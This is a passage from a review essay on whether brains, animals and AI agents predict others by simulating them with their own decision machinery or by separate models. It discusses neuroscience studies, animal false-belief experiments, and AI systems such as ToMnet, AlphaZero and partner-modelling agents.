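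The case for simulation therefore depends on the overlap in the brain. Later work supports this overlap for rewards. *Social training reconfigures prediction errors to shape Self-Other boundaries* cites studies that found simulated reward errors in the medial prefrontal cortex during teaching, observational learning and decisions that benefit others. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which the ventromedial part of the prefrontal cortex encoded reward errors for rewards to oneself and to others. Results are mixed for the striatum, a deeper region central to learning from one's own rewards.

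The overlap may not extend to other kinds of judgement. Suzuki (2022), in *Inferences regarding oneself and others in the human brain*, discusses a study that found distinct medial prefrontal regions for judging one's own confidence and another person's. Signals about other people's actions can also have a simpler source. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* models learners who treat a demonstrator's action as if it were a small reward for doing the same. Such a learner reacts to what others do without predicting it, so an experiment should reward correct prediction and include cases where copying the target would be a mistake.

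### Judging ability and depth of reasoning

People also use their own opinions to judge others' ability. Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013), in *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, asked 25 people to bet on whether a person or an algorithm would correctly forecast the movement of a made-up financial asset. Each forecaster had a fixed chance of being right, so the best strategy was to judge them only by their results. But participants seemed to update their estimate of a forecaster's ability twice, once when they saw whether the forecaster agreed with them and again when they saw the outcome. They gave human forecasters more credit for a correct forecast if they had agreed with it, but did not do this for algorithms.

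This design separates what the participant would do from the evidence about the target, and it shows how the comparison changes when the target is a machine. Here "simulation" only means that participants compared a forecast with their own, not necessarily that they worked out how the forecaster had reached it.

Other experiments vary how far ahead a target reasons. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* reports that most people adapt when their opponent in a strategic game becomes more or less sophisticated, though individuals differ considerably. People could do this either by simulating the opponent with a limited search or by using a learned model of different kinds of opponent. Experimenters could give people a distracting second task instead of cutting search depth, as they would with a program.

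### Neurons that anticipate a partner's choice

A brain scan measures the pooled activity of many neurons, so one active region could contain separate neurons for oneself and for others. Recordings from single neurons can distinguish the two. In *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners*, Grabenhorst, Báez-Mendoza and colleagues (2019) recorded 205 amygdala neurons in two monkeys while each took turns with a partner at a touch screen. The amygdala is a group of nuclei involved in value and social behaviour.

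Each monkey chose between two pictures of its own. One gave a large juice reward 85% of the time, and the other 15%. The researchers reversed these odds partway through and later swapped the pictures between the monkeys, so each monkey could benefit from watching its partner's choices. After the swap, a monkey needed fewer trials to choose the better picture than when it had to learn from scratch.

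Of the 205 neurons, 127 tracked the pictures' value in much the same way whether the monkey had learned it by choosing or by watching. A classifier trained on activity from the partner's turns before the swap could decode the values of the same pictures from activity on the monkey's own turns after the swap.

Mostly different neurons signalled the partner's choices and the monkey's own. Thirty-one carried information about the partner's coming choice, 37 about the monkey's own, and only nine about both. The signals for the partner appeared well before the partner moved. They also resembled a decision in progress, because activity reflected a comparison of the two pictures and was stronger when the choice was easy. In 22 neurons, activity shifted from representing value to representing the choice that followed. Some neurons went on to link the monkey's own choice to an arm movement, but none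 did this for the partner's choice.

Grabenhorst and colleagues call these "simulation neurons" and propose a circuit to explain them. One set of value neurons feeds two decision circuits, and neurons that register whose turn it is determine which of the two runs. This circuit would let a monkey work out its partner's choice without acting on it, and monkeys tried to act on the partner's turn only 0.3% of the time.

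Whether this is simulation depends on whether Hurley's or Heal's definition is used. The monkey's circuit for predicting its partner's choices appears to do the same kind of computation as the circuit for its own choices, which would meet Heal's definition. Hurley requires reuse of the same circuit, and only the valuation stage meets that requirement, because mostly different neurons produce the choice itself. Damage to the shared value neurons should therefore impair both the monkey's choices and its predictions, while damage to its own choice neurons might leave the predictions intact. The researchers recorded the neurons without altering them, so neither effect has been tested directly.

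The result is also a reason to interpret the human scans cautiously. The neurons for self and partner were intermixed, and Grabenhorst and colleagues point out that imaging might have difficulty detecting them because it averages over populations of neurons. The overlap that Suzuki and colleagues found in the prefrontal cortex could hide a similar division, but a finding from a different brain region in another species can't establish that it does.

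### What mirror neurons contribute

Mirror neurons seem at first to be better evidence of reuse, because the same cell responds to the monkey's own action and to another's. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* (Joiner, Piva and colleagues, 2017) describes how this discovery became associated with simulation theory. On this interpretation, a monkey understands another's grasp by partly activating its own commands for grasping.

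Ordinary association is a less demanding explanation. A monkey usually sees its own hand when it grasps something, so neurons that help produce the movement could become linked to the sight of it. They would then respond to another monkey's hand because it looks similar, and the response might result from recognising the action rather than cause the recognition. *Seven computations of the social brain* describes the interpretation of the mirror system as still under debate.

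Mirror neurons may help a monkey recognise actions, but a response to a grasp already under way doesn't show that the monkey predicted which object its partner would want. The amygdala neurons did signal the choice in advance, but they lacked the overlap between self and other that made mirror neurons attractive to simulationists. A clear case of simulation needs both advance prediction and shared decision machinery, and neither discovery provides both.

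### Povinelli's objection

Behavioural experiments on animals have to deal with a more basic possibility, that the animal represents no mental states at all. Joiner and colleagues report that monkeys and chimpanzees, given a chance to steal food, prefer to take it from someone who can't see them. An animal that understands seeing would do this, but so would one that had only learned that competitors chase thieves when their eyes are open and facing the food.

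The psychologist Daniel Povinelli argued that better versions of the same experiment can't solve this problem. An animal has to infer what another sees from things it can observe, such as the direction of a face or the position of a wall. If it can use these cues to infer "he sees the food" and then predict "he will defend it", it could also have learned to predict the defence directly from the cues. Animals using either method would make the same predictions in every experiment where the cues are visible and familiar. The objection applies equally to an AI system that has seen thousands of agents react to what is in front of them.

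### Predicting others from one's own experience

Cecilia Heyes proposed a way around the problem in 1998. A chimpanzee would try on two pairs of goggles with different coloured rims, and find that it could see through one pair but not the other. It would then choose between the advice of two people, each wearing one of the pairs. The goggles would look the same from the outside except for the colour of their rims, and the chimpanzee would never have seen anyone behave differently depending on the colour, so it could choose correctly only by applying its own experience to someone else.

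Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues (2016) tested ravens, which hide food and protect it from thieves. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole themselves. Later they hid food while a loudspeaker in the next room played the sounds of another raven. When the peephole was open, they guarded their food much as they did when a competitor was watching through a window. When it was closed, they behaved as if they were alone, although the sounds were the same. No other raven was present, so they could not have been responding to the direction of a competitor's gaze.

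Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) combined the idea with a false-belief task for great apes. Some apes handled an opaque barrier, while others handled one that looked the same from a distance but was transparent close up. All of them then watched a film in which a man went behind such a barrier while someone moved the object he wanted and then took it away. Only the apes that had handled the opaque barrier tended to look towards where he had last seen the object, as though expecting him to search there. Both groups saw the same film, so nothing visible in it can explain the difference.

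These experiments show that the animals do not rely on a rule linking visible features of the scene directly to what the other will do, but they do not exclude every rule that leaves out mental states. An ape could learn from its own experience that the barrier belongs with walls and other things that block the way to an object, and then apply a rule it already had, that agents behind walls go back to where the object was when they last faced it. A raven might treat an open peephole as a small window and guard its food accordingly. In both cases the animal would be using its own experience to classify an object, without necessarily understanding that anyone else can see.

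A stricter test needs an experience whose effects the animal has never observed in others, however those effects are described. It is hard to be sure of that with an ape that has watched people and other apes for years, but researchers can control an AI system's entire training history. For example, they could let a network learn from its own experience that standing in a blue fog hides nearby objects, never show it another agent whose view is blocked in any way, and then have it predict where an agent in the fog will search. They could compare its predictions with those of a second network that can see through the same fog.

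Success would be strong evidence against a behavioural rule, but it would not show whether the network was using simulation or a separate model. The network could have stored the fact that fog blocks sight and applied it to agents in general. To distinguish between the two, researchers would again have to change the predictor, in this case by changing how the network itself searches in the fog.

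## AI systems built to model other agents

Changing the predictor is a useful test only if it correctly classifies systems whose mechanism researchers already know. A system whose code makes it run its own policy on another agent's situation can serve as a positive control, which a valid test must classify as a simulator. If the code instead uses a separate network to predict the other agent, the system can serve as a negative control. Networks can also develop agent models that nobody built into them, but such networks can't serve as controls because the test has to identify their mechanism.

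### Inferring a goal with one's own policy

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) presents an agent that infers another agent's goal by working out which goal would have led it to act the same way. The agent was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training makes those that earn reward more likely.

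In their coin game, two agents move around an 8 × 8 grid with coins of three colours. Each agent has a goal colour that the other can't see. The pair earns reward for collecting coins of either agent's colour and loses reward for collecting coins of the third, so each agent does better if it can identify its partner's colour.

An agent's network takes three inputs: the state of the grid, its own goal and its estimate of the partner's goal. It outputs a probability for each action. To predict the partner, the agent runs the same network from the partner's position with the two goals swapped:

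own action = f(own position, own goal, estimated goal; θ)

partner's action = f(partner's position, estimated goal, own goal; θ)

Here θ stands for the network's connection strengths, which are the same in both lines. The inference takes five steps.

1. The agent starts by treating every possible goal as equally likely.
2. It sees the partner act.
3. It runs its own network from the partner's position and checks how probable that action was under its current estimate of the goal.
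4. It adjusts the estimate, leaving θ alone, to make the observed action more probable. It usually repeats this ten times per turn.
5. It uses the most likely goal when it chooses its own next action.

Suppose the agent would step left with probability 0.8 if it were collecting orange coins and 0.2 if it were collecting cyan ones. When its partner steps left, the agent shifts its estimate of the partner's goal towards orange.

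The agent simulates its partner by design. Only the agent's own rewards change θ, and it never trains on its partner's actions. The swap also builds in an egocentric error that Raileanu and colleagues do not discuss. The simulated partner receives the agent's true goal as an input, but the real partner has to guess it. Early in a game, the agent should therefore overestimate how helpful its partner can be.

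In about 60–80% of episodes, the agents settled on the right goal and kept to it until the end. Going from one to five adjustments per turn improved performance in the coin game by 6.9%, but going from ten to twenty improved it by less than 0.45%. In a competitive game about collecting ingredients for recipes, the simulating agents won about 75–80% of the time against agents of other designs.

One of those designs trains a second network to predict the other player's actions and passes that network's internal state to the policy. In the coin game, the network predicted about half of the partner's actions correctly, but the agent collected no more coins of the partner's colour than of the harmful third colour. This doesn't show that simulation is the better method, because the simulating agent received an explicit goal in the same format as its own, while this agent had to learn to interpret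 an unlabelled internal state. A fairer comparison would use a separate network that also outputs a goal.

The simulator's lead shrank in a game where one player must stand on a switch to open a door for the other. In this game, an agent can't use its own policy to predict its partner until it has learned both roles.

An agent may simulate another agent successfully without inferring its goal. Krebbers, in *How Theory of Mind outperforms associative learning*, built a negotiating agent that uses a copy of its own network to simulate how its opponent will answer each of 81 possible offers. The players trade coloured chips that they need to reach one of twelve hidden goals. On all three boards tested, the simulator's average score over 20 runs was higher than that of an opponent that started with the same network. But the probability it gave to the opponent's true goal stayed near one in twelve,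 no better than chance. Krebbers suspects that the networks had learned to make offers that were generally good on the board, whatever their own goal. If so, no method could have inferred goals from the offers, and a test that relied on goal inference would wrongly fail an agent known to simulate its opponent.

### A network that only observes

ToMnet, the observer network introduced earlier, dates from the same year and takes the opposite approach. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained its three parts together. A character net summarises an agent's past episodes as a short list of numbers. A mental net summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A prediction net combines both summaries with the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next action, which object it will eventually take and which squares it will visit.

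In the harder experiments, the targets were trained networks. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. For agents ToMnet had never observed, its average loss in predicting the next action was 1.12 nats without the two summaries and 0.73 with them. When the researchers shuffled the character summaries, so that ToMnet often used the wrong agent's summary, the loss rose to 1.69. Giving all five actions equal probability would have given a loss of 1.61. ToMnet's predictions therefore depend causally on what it has stored about the particular agent it is predicting.

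Rabinowitz and colleagues also gave ToMnet a version of the false-belief task. An agent sees its target object, then walks away to reach a required waypoint. When it arrives, the objects may swap places, sometimes out of the agent's sight. ToMnet's input included the whole grid, but it correctly predicted that an agent that had missed the swap would head back to the target's old location. It did so even when its training had included no swaps, though it overestimated how much distant changes would affect the agents.

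A system with no policy of its own can therefore pass a false-belief task, so passing one is not evidence of simulation. Povinelli's objection also applies, because ToMnet may have learned only that agents react to what is near them. But when agents differed in how far they could see, a rule with one fixed distance would not have been enough, and ToMnet inferred each agent's range from its past behaviour.

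*ToMCAT* (2025) adapts this design to teams, with a single model that predicts several types of teammate from the viewpoints of different observers.

### Game search with one network for both sides

Game-playing programs had been simulating their opponents for much longer, though people rarely described it that way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.

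Before it moves, AlphaZero plays out many possible continuations. At each turn in these continuations, it favours moves that its network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. It chooses moves for both sides the same way, judging each position from the viewpoint of the side to move. It then bases its real move on how often it tried each option. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its position estimates closer to the actual game results.

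This is simulation with no correction for who the opponent is (c = 0 in the earlier formula). AlphaZero predicts the same reply from a timid opponent as from an aggressive one. That did little harm against strong opponents, and AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. But Silver and colleagues measured how well AlphaZero played, not how well it predicted its opponents' moves. A program can predict poorly and still win if its moves are good against the best reply.

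AlphaZero could mispredict the reply of an exact copy of itself, because it searches that reply less than the copy would. Suppose AlphaZero simulates 800 continuations before moving, and 500 of them begin with the move it chooses. It predicts the reply from those 500, while the copy uses 800 to choose it. A test of target complexity should therefore count the search AlphaZero devotes to the opponent's move, not its total search.

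Both players in chess can see the whole board, so AlphaZero never has to set aside private knowledge. It therefore can't serve as a control for tests of belief.

### Artificial Empathy

Agents in the coin game receive their partner's position and actions as inputs. The system in *Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) receives only a stream of observations, from which it has to work out which moving thing is an agent and what that agent's policy is.

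They begin with a *prior agent*, which learns to collect three pieces of food on a 15 × 15 grid. It earns a reward of 1 for each piece and loses 0.01 per step. The agent has an encoder that turns a picture of the grid into an internal state, a transition model that predicts the next state for each action, and a Q-network that scores states by their expected future reward. Another agent, the *expert*, learns to reach the lower-left edge of the same grid for a reward of 1, with the same penalty per step.

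The Artificial Empathy system starts with copies of the prior agent's three networks and then watches the expert. For every possible action, it predicts the state that would follow and scores it. It turns the scores into action probabilities, with higher probabilities for actions that lead to better states. Its prediction of the next state is a sum over the actions:

p\*(s′ | s, A) = Σ P(aᵢ) × q′(s′ | s, aᵢ)

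Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one and A is the assumption that an agent is acting. P(aᵢ) is the probability of action i, and q′ is the transition model's prediction of what that action would lead to. Training reduces a loss with five terms:

L = D(p‖p\*) + 10 × H(P) + 100 × R_encoder + 1000 × R_transition + 1000 × R_Q

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the next state encoded from the next observation and the predicted next state. H(P) is the entropy of the action probabilities. It is highest when all actions are equally likely, so penalising it makes the system commit to an action. Each R is the mean squared difference between one of the system's networks and the prior agent's version of it. The R terms keep the system close to the prior agent, much as a low c keeps a prediction close to the predictor's own policy.

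The researchers added a decoy that wanders at random. If it moves in four directions with equal probability, no policy can predict its moves with an average loss below ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. The expert's moves are much more predictable, so the system reduces its loss more by explaining the expert.

Kuhn and colleagues then had the system play the edge game using the scores it had reconstructed. After 35 episodes, its average performance over five runs was far better than that of a random walk and approached that of the trained agent. They conclude that the system had implicitly distinguished the agent from the decoy.

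The result shows that the method can work, but not that it works because of the prior agent. The paper reports no run that starts from random weights or omits the R terms, so the same system might have learned to imitate the expert without the prior. A random walk is also easier to reject as a decoy than an object moving along a fixed track, which would be predictable without being an agent. Kuhn and colleagues say that they chose a structurally similar prior agent by hand and have not tested how performance declines as the prior and the target diverge.

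The system is also hard to classify. If researchers retrained the prior agent before copying it, the system's predictions would probably change, but retraining it after the system had finished learning would not affect them. By Hurley's standard of reuse, the finished system is a separate model that started out as a copy of the self.

### Predicting one's own attention

To model another agent, a network might also reuse its model of itself instead of its decision-making machinery. According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, the schema, and uses the same machinery to model the attention of others. In neural networks, *attention* is a mechanism that gives some parts of the input more influence than others.

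*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of connecting attention to a network that monitors it. In the version closest to attention schema theory, a recurrent network learns to predict the agent's attention and can switch parts of it off. Agents with this design did best in two cooperative games, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage "marginal". They measured the team's reward, which doesn't show whether the agents predicted each other better.

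Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested this more directly in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained image classification networks, some with an attention schema and some without. They then froze all but each network's final layers, and trained those layers to tell another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones. Guessing would be right half the time. Each figure is an average of 27 measurements.

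| | Target with a schema | Target without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor with a schema | 80.9% | 54.6% |
| Predictor without a schema | 70.6% | 52.8% |

A schema in the predictor raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points if the target also had one, but by only 2 if it did not. A schema in the target raised accuracy much more, by 18 to 26 points. Similarity between predictor and target would not produce this pattern, because predictors without a schema were more accurate on targets with one than on targets without one.

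Learning to predict itself may make a network easier for others to predict. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict their own internal activity while classifying digits, images or film reviews. The networks became simpler by two measures, generally more so when training gave self-prediction more weight.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the schema helped only by making the predictor more complex. They retrained the networks on image classification instead of the attention task, and the schema made no significant difference (p = 0.46). This result is some evidence against the complexity explanation, but the analysis had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so the schema could still have a modest general benefit.

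In a final experiment, pairs of networks coloured a picture together and lost reward when they chose the same pixels. Average reward was 2.04 when both had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, as though its partner had become easier to anticipate.

None of these results shows simulation. The predictors in the first experiment learned from labelled examples of other networks' attention. They classified patterns as real or not, but did not predict what the target would do.

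### Which systems can serve as controls

The agent of Raileanu and colleagues is the best positive control for simulation that takes the target's goal into account, and AlphaZero is the best for simulation that makes no correction. ToMnet is a clear negative control for belief tasks, but researchers can't use it in a test that changes the predictor's policy, because it has no policy. The rival agent with a second network is more useful for that test, because researchers can retrain its policy without changing the second network.

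Raileanu and colleagues also built a more demanding negative control, a policy network with an extra output trained to predict the other player's next action. The network never computes what it would do in the other player's position, so it doesn't simulate. But its choices and predictions depend on the same internal layers, so damage to those layers would impair both. A test that treated joint failure as proof of simulation would misclassify this network as a simulator.

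*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a theoretical agent that raises a similar problem. The agent predicts its own behaviour along with its environment's, and can treat its own actions as evidence about other agents. A change in its policy could therefore shift its predictions even if it does not simulate those agents.

There is no ready-made control for partial correction. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) proposes that a machine should simulate others with its own thinking process when it has no evidence about them, which implies that c starts at zero and rises with experience. Researchers could build a simple control by mixing the predictions of a simulator and a separate network in a fixed proportion, which a valid test should recover.

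| System | Source of its predictions | Use as a control | Closest existing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-other modelling (Raileanu and colleagues) | Own policy with the goals swapped | Positive | Accuracy by number of adjustments |
| AlphaZero (Silver and colleagues) | Own network and search | Positive, without correction | Playing strength by thinking time |
| Policy with a second network (Raileanu and colleagues) | Network trained on the other's actions | Negative | Overall accuracy, about 50% |
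| Policy with an extra output (Raileanu and colleagues) | Layers shared with the policy | Negative, demanding | Overall accuracy, about 50% |
| ToMnet (Rabinowitz and colleagues) | Observer with no policy | Negative, for belief tasks | Error by distance from the training population |
| Artificial Empathy (Kuhn and colleagues) | Modified copy of a prior agent | Borderline | Imitation of one expert |
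| Attention-schema networks (Farrell and colleagues) | Classifier trained on others' attention | Neither | Accuracy with and without a schema |

None of these papers measures how prediction error changes as the target becomes more complex or less like the predictor. The closest measurement is ToMnet's error on agents at different distances from its training population. Thinking time in AlphaZero and the number of adjustments in the coin game are properties of the predictor, not the target.

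Measuring divergence in the coin game would also require targets that differ from the simulating agent in how they decide, for example by avoiding walls or planning fewer steps ahead. The agent starts with no assumption about which goal its partner has, so a partner with a different colour should be no harder to predict than one with the same colour. If the experiment varied only goals, the error curve would be flat, and an agent known to simulate would look as if it used a separate model. The agent can't represent a difference in how a target decides as a goal, so it should make wrong predictions about that target and may also infer the wrong colour.

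## What trained game-playing agents represent about partners and opponents

The coin-game agent simulates its partner because its designers programmed it to. Most trained agents have no component built for modelling other agents. They are rewarded for finishing a task or winning a game, and may learn about the agents around them if doing so increases their reward.

### How fast a partner works

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied agents that play Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two agents cook and serve soup in a small kitchen. The researchers trained one agent, which they call the ego agent, with a variety of partners. It was an ordinary recurrent network that earned reward for each soup the team delivered. Early in training, it also earned a shrinking bonus for useful steps, such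 as putting onions in the pot.

Each partner could prepare ingredients or serve soup, and had a fixed speed at each job, set as a waiting time between actions. One partner might wait 1 timestep when preparing and 9 when serving, while another might do the reverse. The ego agent always waited 2 timesteps. It received no information about a partner's speeds except what it could observe, but it had an extra action that told the partner which job to do.

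In training, the partners' waiting times were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9. In testing, they were 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10, so most test partners had at least one waiting time that was new to the ego agent. With these partners, the ego agent delivered more soup than an agent without memory or a recurrent agent that had trained with only one partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at.

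Mon-Williams and colleagues then recorded the ego agent's memory while it worked with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, 20 times for each combination. They trained probes to read the partner's speed at each job. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the ego agent spent more time with the partner, and it was highest for the agent that had trained with varied partners. However, the researchers trained each probe on 16 of the 20 episodes with a given partner and tested it on the other four, which is easier than testing it on new partners.

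In another experiment, the partner changed without warning. The researchers trained an ego agent in 600-timestep episodes, and in half of these episodes the partner changed at a random point. They tested the agent in three layouts with a partner that was fast at preparing and slow at serving, then replaced this partner at timestep 300 with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered after the change because the ego agent switched from assigning mostly preparation to assigning mostly serving. Its memory also came to resemble its memory in episodes spent entirely with the second kind of partner.

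This makes it likely that the ego agent uses what it stores about speed, although the researchers did not alter its memory to check. They suggest copying the memory from the end of one episode into the start of another with the same partner, to see whether the agent adapts faster. A stricter test would be to give the agent the memory from an episode with a fast server while it works with a slow one. If it uses the stored speed, it should wrongly assign serving.

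### Why influence over the partner matters

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained an agent with the same variety of partners but without the power to assign jobs. They switched the partner's job halfway through so the agent could still observe both speeds. Probes recovered much less about speed from this agent's memory, even less than from the agent trained with a single partner.

The likely reason is that the information was less useful. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a team delivers 10 soups when the partner has its faster job and 4 when it has its slower one. An ego agent that assigns jobs at random averages 7 soups, while one that knows the partner's speeds gets 10. If someone else assigns the jobs at random, the team averages 7 whether or not the ego agent knows the speeds, unless it can use them in some other way, so training does little to make the network store them. When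 the researchers made the ego agent faster, it tended to learn a policy that ignored the partner's abilities, probably for the same reason.

Two other differences could have contributed. An agent that assigns jobs can test its partner on each job whenever it needs to, so it may get better evidence about the partner's speeds. Its memory probably also records which job it has assigned. Since it tends to assign the job the partner does faster, a probe could partly infer the partner's speeds from those assignments. Training a probe on the assignments alone would show how much of the accuracy they explain.

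The agent trained with one partner had no reason to learn to tell partners apart, yet its memory still contained some information about their speeds. This information may just be a trace of recent events, such as how often the partner moved.

An agent can benefit from knowing its partner's ability even when it can't assign jobs. In a third experiment, "blind" agents received only their own position, the direction they were facing and what they were holding. Their partners only prepared ingredients, and they differed in how often they acted at random, not in how fast they were. An agent that noticed its partner was unreliable could do more of the preparation itself. With six new partners in five layouts, blind agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory.

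Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner modelling emerges even in blind agents, but these figures measure only performance. A blind agent without memory can't keep track of what it has already done, so its low score is weak evidence about partner modelling. The recurrent agent is a better comparison, but it might have scored lower simply because it had learned a routine that worked only with its original partner.

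### Speed and decisions

The speed information is an agent model in the sense used here if the ego agent uses it to influence its partner. But encoding a speed is not simulation, because a speed is not a decision. The ego agent chooses the partner's job itself, so it doesn't have to predict that choice and needs only information about how quickly the work will get done.

The ego agent couldn't learn its partner's waiting time through simulation. If it ran its own policy from the partner's position, it would assume that the partner works as fast as it does, with a waiting time of 2 timesteps. It can learn that a partner waits 9 timesteps only from what happens in the kitchen. An egocentric error would be an estimate biased towards 2, but the probes' overall accuracy doesn't show the direction of their errors.

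The agent may have learned a simple separate model, with one number for each job, or something closer to a behavioural rule, such as "if the pot has been empty for a long time, change the partner's job". To follow such a rule, the agent must remember how long the pot has been empty, and a probe could use that memory to estimate the partner's speed.

### Where a partner is heading

An agent can predict a partner's future choices better from the partner's goal than from its speed. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a 2026 blog post, describes one researcher's preliminary attempt to find a representation of the partner's goal in an agent's network. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 × 7 grid and have to reach goals at the top through three narrow corridors. Each agent knows only its own goal, and they lose reward if they collide. Their network is recurrent, and its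 memory keeps a separate set of values for each square of the grid.

The researcher trained probes to predict from one agent's memory which corridor the other would take. The probes' macro F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and weights the three corridors equally, rose from 0.344 at the start of an episode to 0.903 by the fifth step. Guessing scores about 0.33.

The partner's visible position may explain much of this rise. On such a small grid, an agent can be in its corridor or just below it after five steps, so a probe could identify the corridor even if the network recorded only where its partner was standing. Evidence that the network had inferred a goal would have to come from information that a probe trained on the visible grid could not find.

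The researcher also tested whether changing the agent's memory would change its behaviour. For each corridor, the probe had learned a pattern of activity that indicated the partner was going there. The researcher added one of these patterns to the agent's memory during an episode, to simulate a belief that the partner was heading for that corridor. The agent's action probabilities changed slightly at that step, but its later behaviour did not. Only the pattern for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random pattern, and that effect was just 1.35 times as large.

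The post's explanation is that the network may choose its actions using a different pattern from the one that best predicts the partner's corridor. The network may also not use the information, or the agent may have quickly corrected the false belief because it could still see its partner. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The researcher then tried a similar intervention in Overcooked, adding a pattern associated with dishes to the memory of an agent that other people had trained. The team's score fell by 20 points, but it was impossible to tell what the agent now "believed" about the dish or who was holding it.

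A more basic problem is that both agents in the corridor experiment ran the same network. The post calls this a "massive confound" because the partner's goal might be readable only as a by-product of the shared connections. For example, the pattern that makes an agent go left might also activate at the sight of any agent on the left. A probe would then find the partner's goal even though the network had inferred nothing about the partner.

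Shared weights also make it impossible to test for simulation by comparing different targets. Given the same goal and view, the two agents have the same policy, so an agent that predicted its partner by running its own policy would make the same predictions as one with an accurate separate model of the partner. Retraining the network wouldn't help, because it would change the predictor and the target together. Mon-Williams and colleagues avoided this by training the partners' networks separately and freezing them before training the ego agent.

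### The opponent's reply in chess

In chess, a good move often depends on how the opponent will reply. AlphaZero evaluates possible replies with an explicit search. Leela Chess Zero, a similar program, also searches, but its network can play strong chess without doing so, choosing a move in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether this network had learned to look ahead internally. The version they studied had learned by imitating the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, not from reward.

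The researchers count each side's turn as a separate move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a much smaller network did not. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, meaning that the smaller network gave it a probability of at least 50%.

Their main tool was *activation patching*, a kind of causal intervention. It takes four steps.

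1. Run the network on a puzzle and record the probability it gives to the right move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn, so that this move is no longer good, and run the network again.
3. Return to the original puzzle, but replace the network's activity for one square in one layer with its activity from the changed position.
4. Measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

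A large fall means that the replaced activity carried information the network needed. In the tenth of the network's 15 layers, replacing the activity on the square where the player's piece would land on the third move had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. The network was therefore using information about a move it would not make until after the opponent had replied. Excluding the first move's destination and the square changed in step 2, the most important other square in each puzzle had a much smaller effect on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

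The researchers also found that one attention head, a component that controls how much one square influences another, carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles, equivalent to the probability of the correct move falling from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could predict the third move, which is the player's, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

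The square of the opponent's reply was not similarly important. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the reply may have been too obvious or that the method may miss it. Suppose a player sacrifices a rook, and the opponent's best defence still loses. If patching removes that defence from the network's calculations, the network rates the sacrifice at least as highly as before, so the move's probability doesn't fall. The test could therefore miss the reply even if the network represents and uses it.

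Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used both patching and probes to look for the opponent's moves. He sorted the puzzles by which moves ended on the same square and extended the analysis to the seventh move. Patching again found no significant direct role for the opponent's second or fourth move when no other move ended on the same square. But probes could read both moves with high accuracy, usually best in layer 13. The network therefore holds information about the opponent's replies, though it is not clear how it uses that information.

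The opponent's fourth move was harder to read from the network than the player's fifth, even though it comes sooner. The network seems to use similar mechanisms for the player's third, fifth and seventh moves, though the effect of the seventh is small. If it found the opponent's moves by running the same mechanisms from the other side of the board, the results for those moves might look more like the results for the player's own. The difference is weak evidence against reuse, because the patching measure is less sensitive to the opponent's moves.

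Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was divided between two first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, which suggests that it compares continuations. He says he can't determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

The choice of puzzles is a bigger problem for the question of simulation. In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. A behavioural rule, "they take the piece", would predict most of these replies. So would simulation or a separate model of how people play, because almost any competent player would make the same move. Like AlphaZero, the network can't distinguish a timid opponent from an aggressive one. To separate the explanations, researchers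 would need positions where the network's own choice differs from the typical player's, and a way to find out which of the two moves it predicts for the opponent.

Researchers would also have to establish what determines the network's own move, which may not be look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles the network "forgets", to see whether look-ahead fails or works normally and is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override it. If so, a network could correctly foresee the opponent's reply and still choose its move on other grounds.

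### Activity shared between self and other

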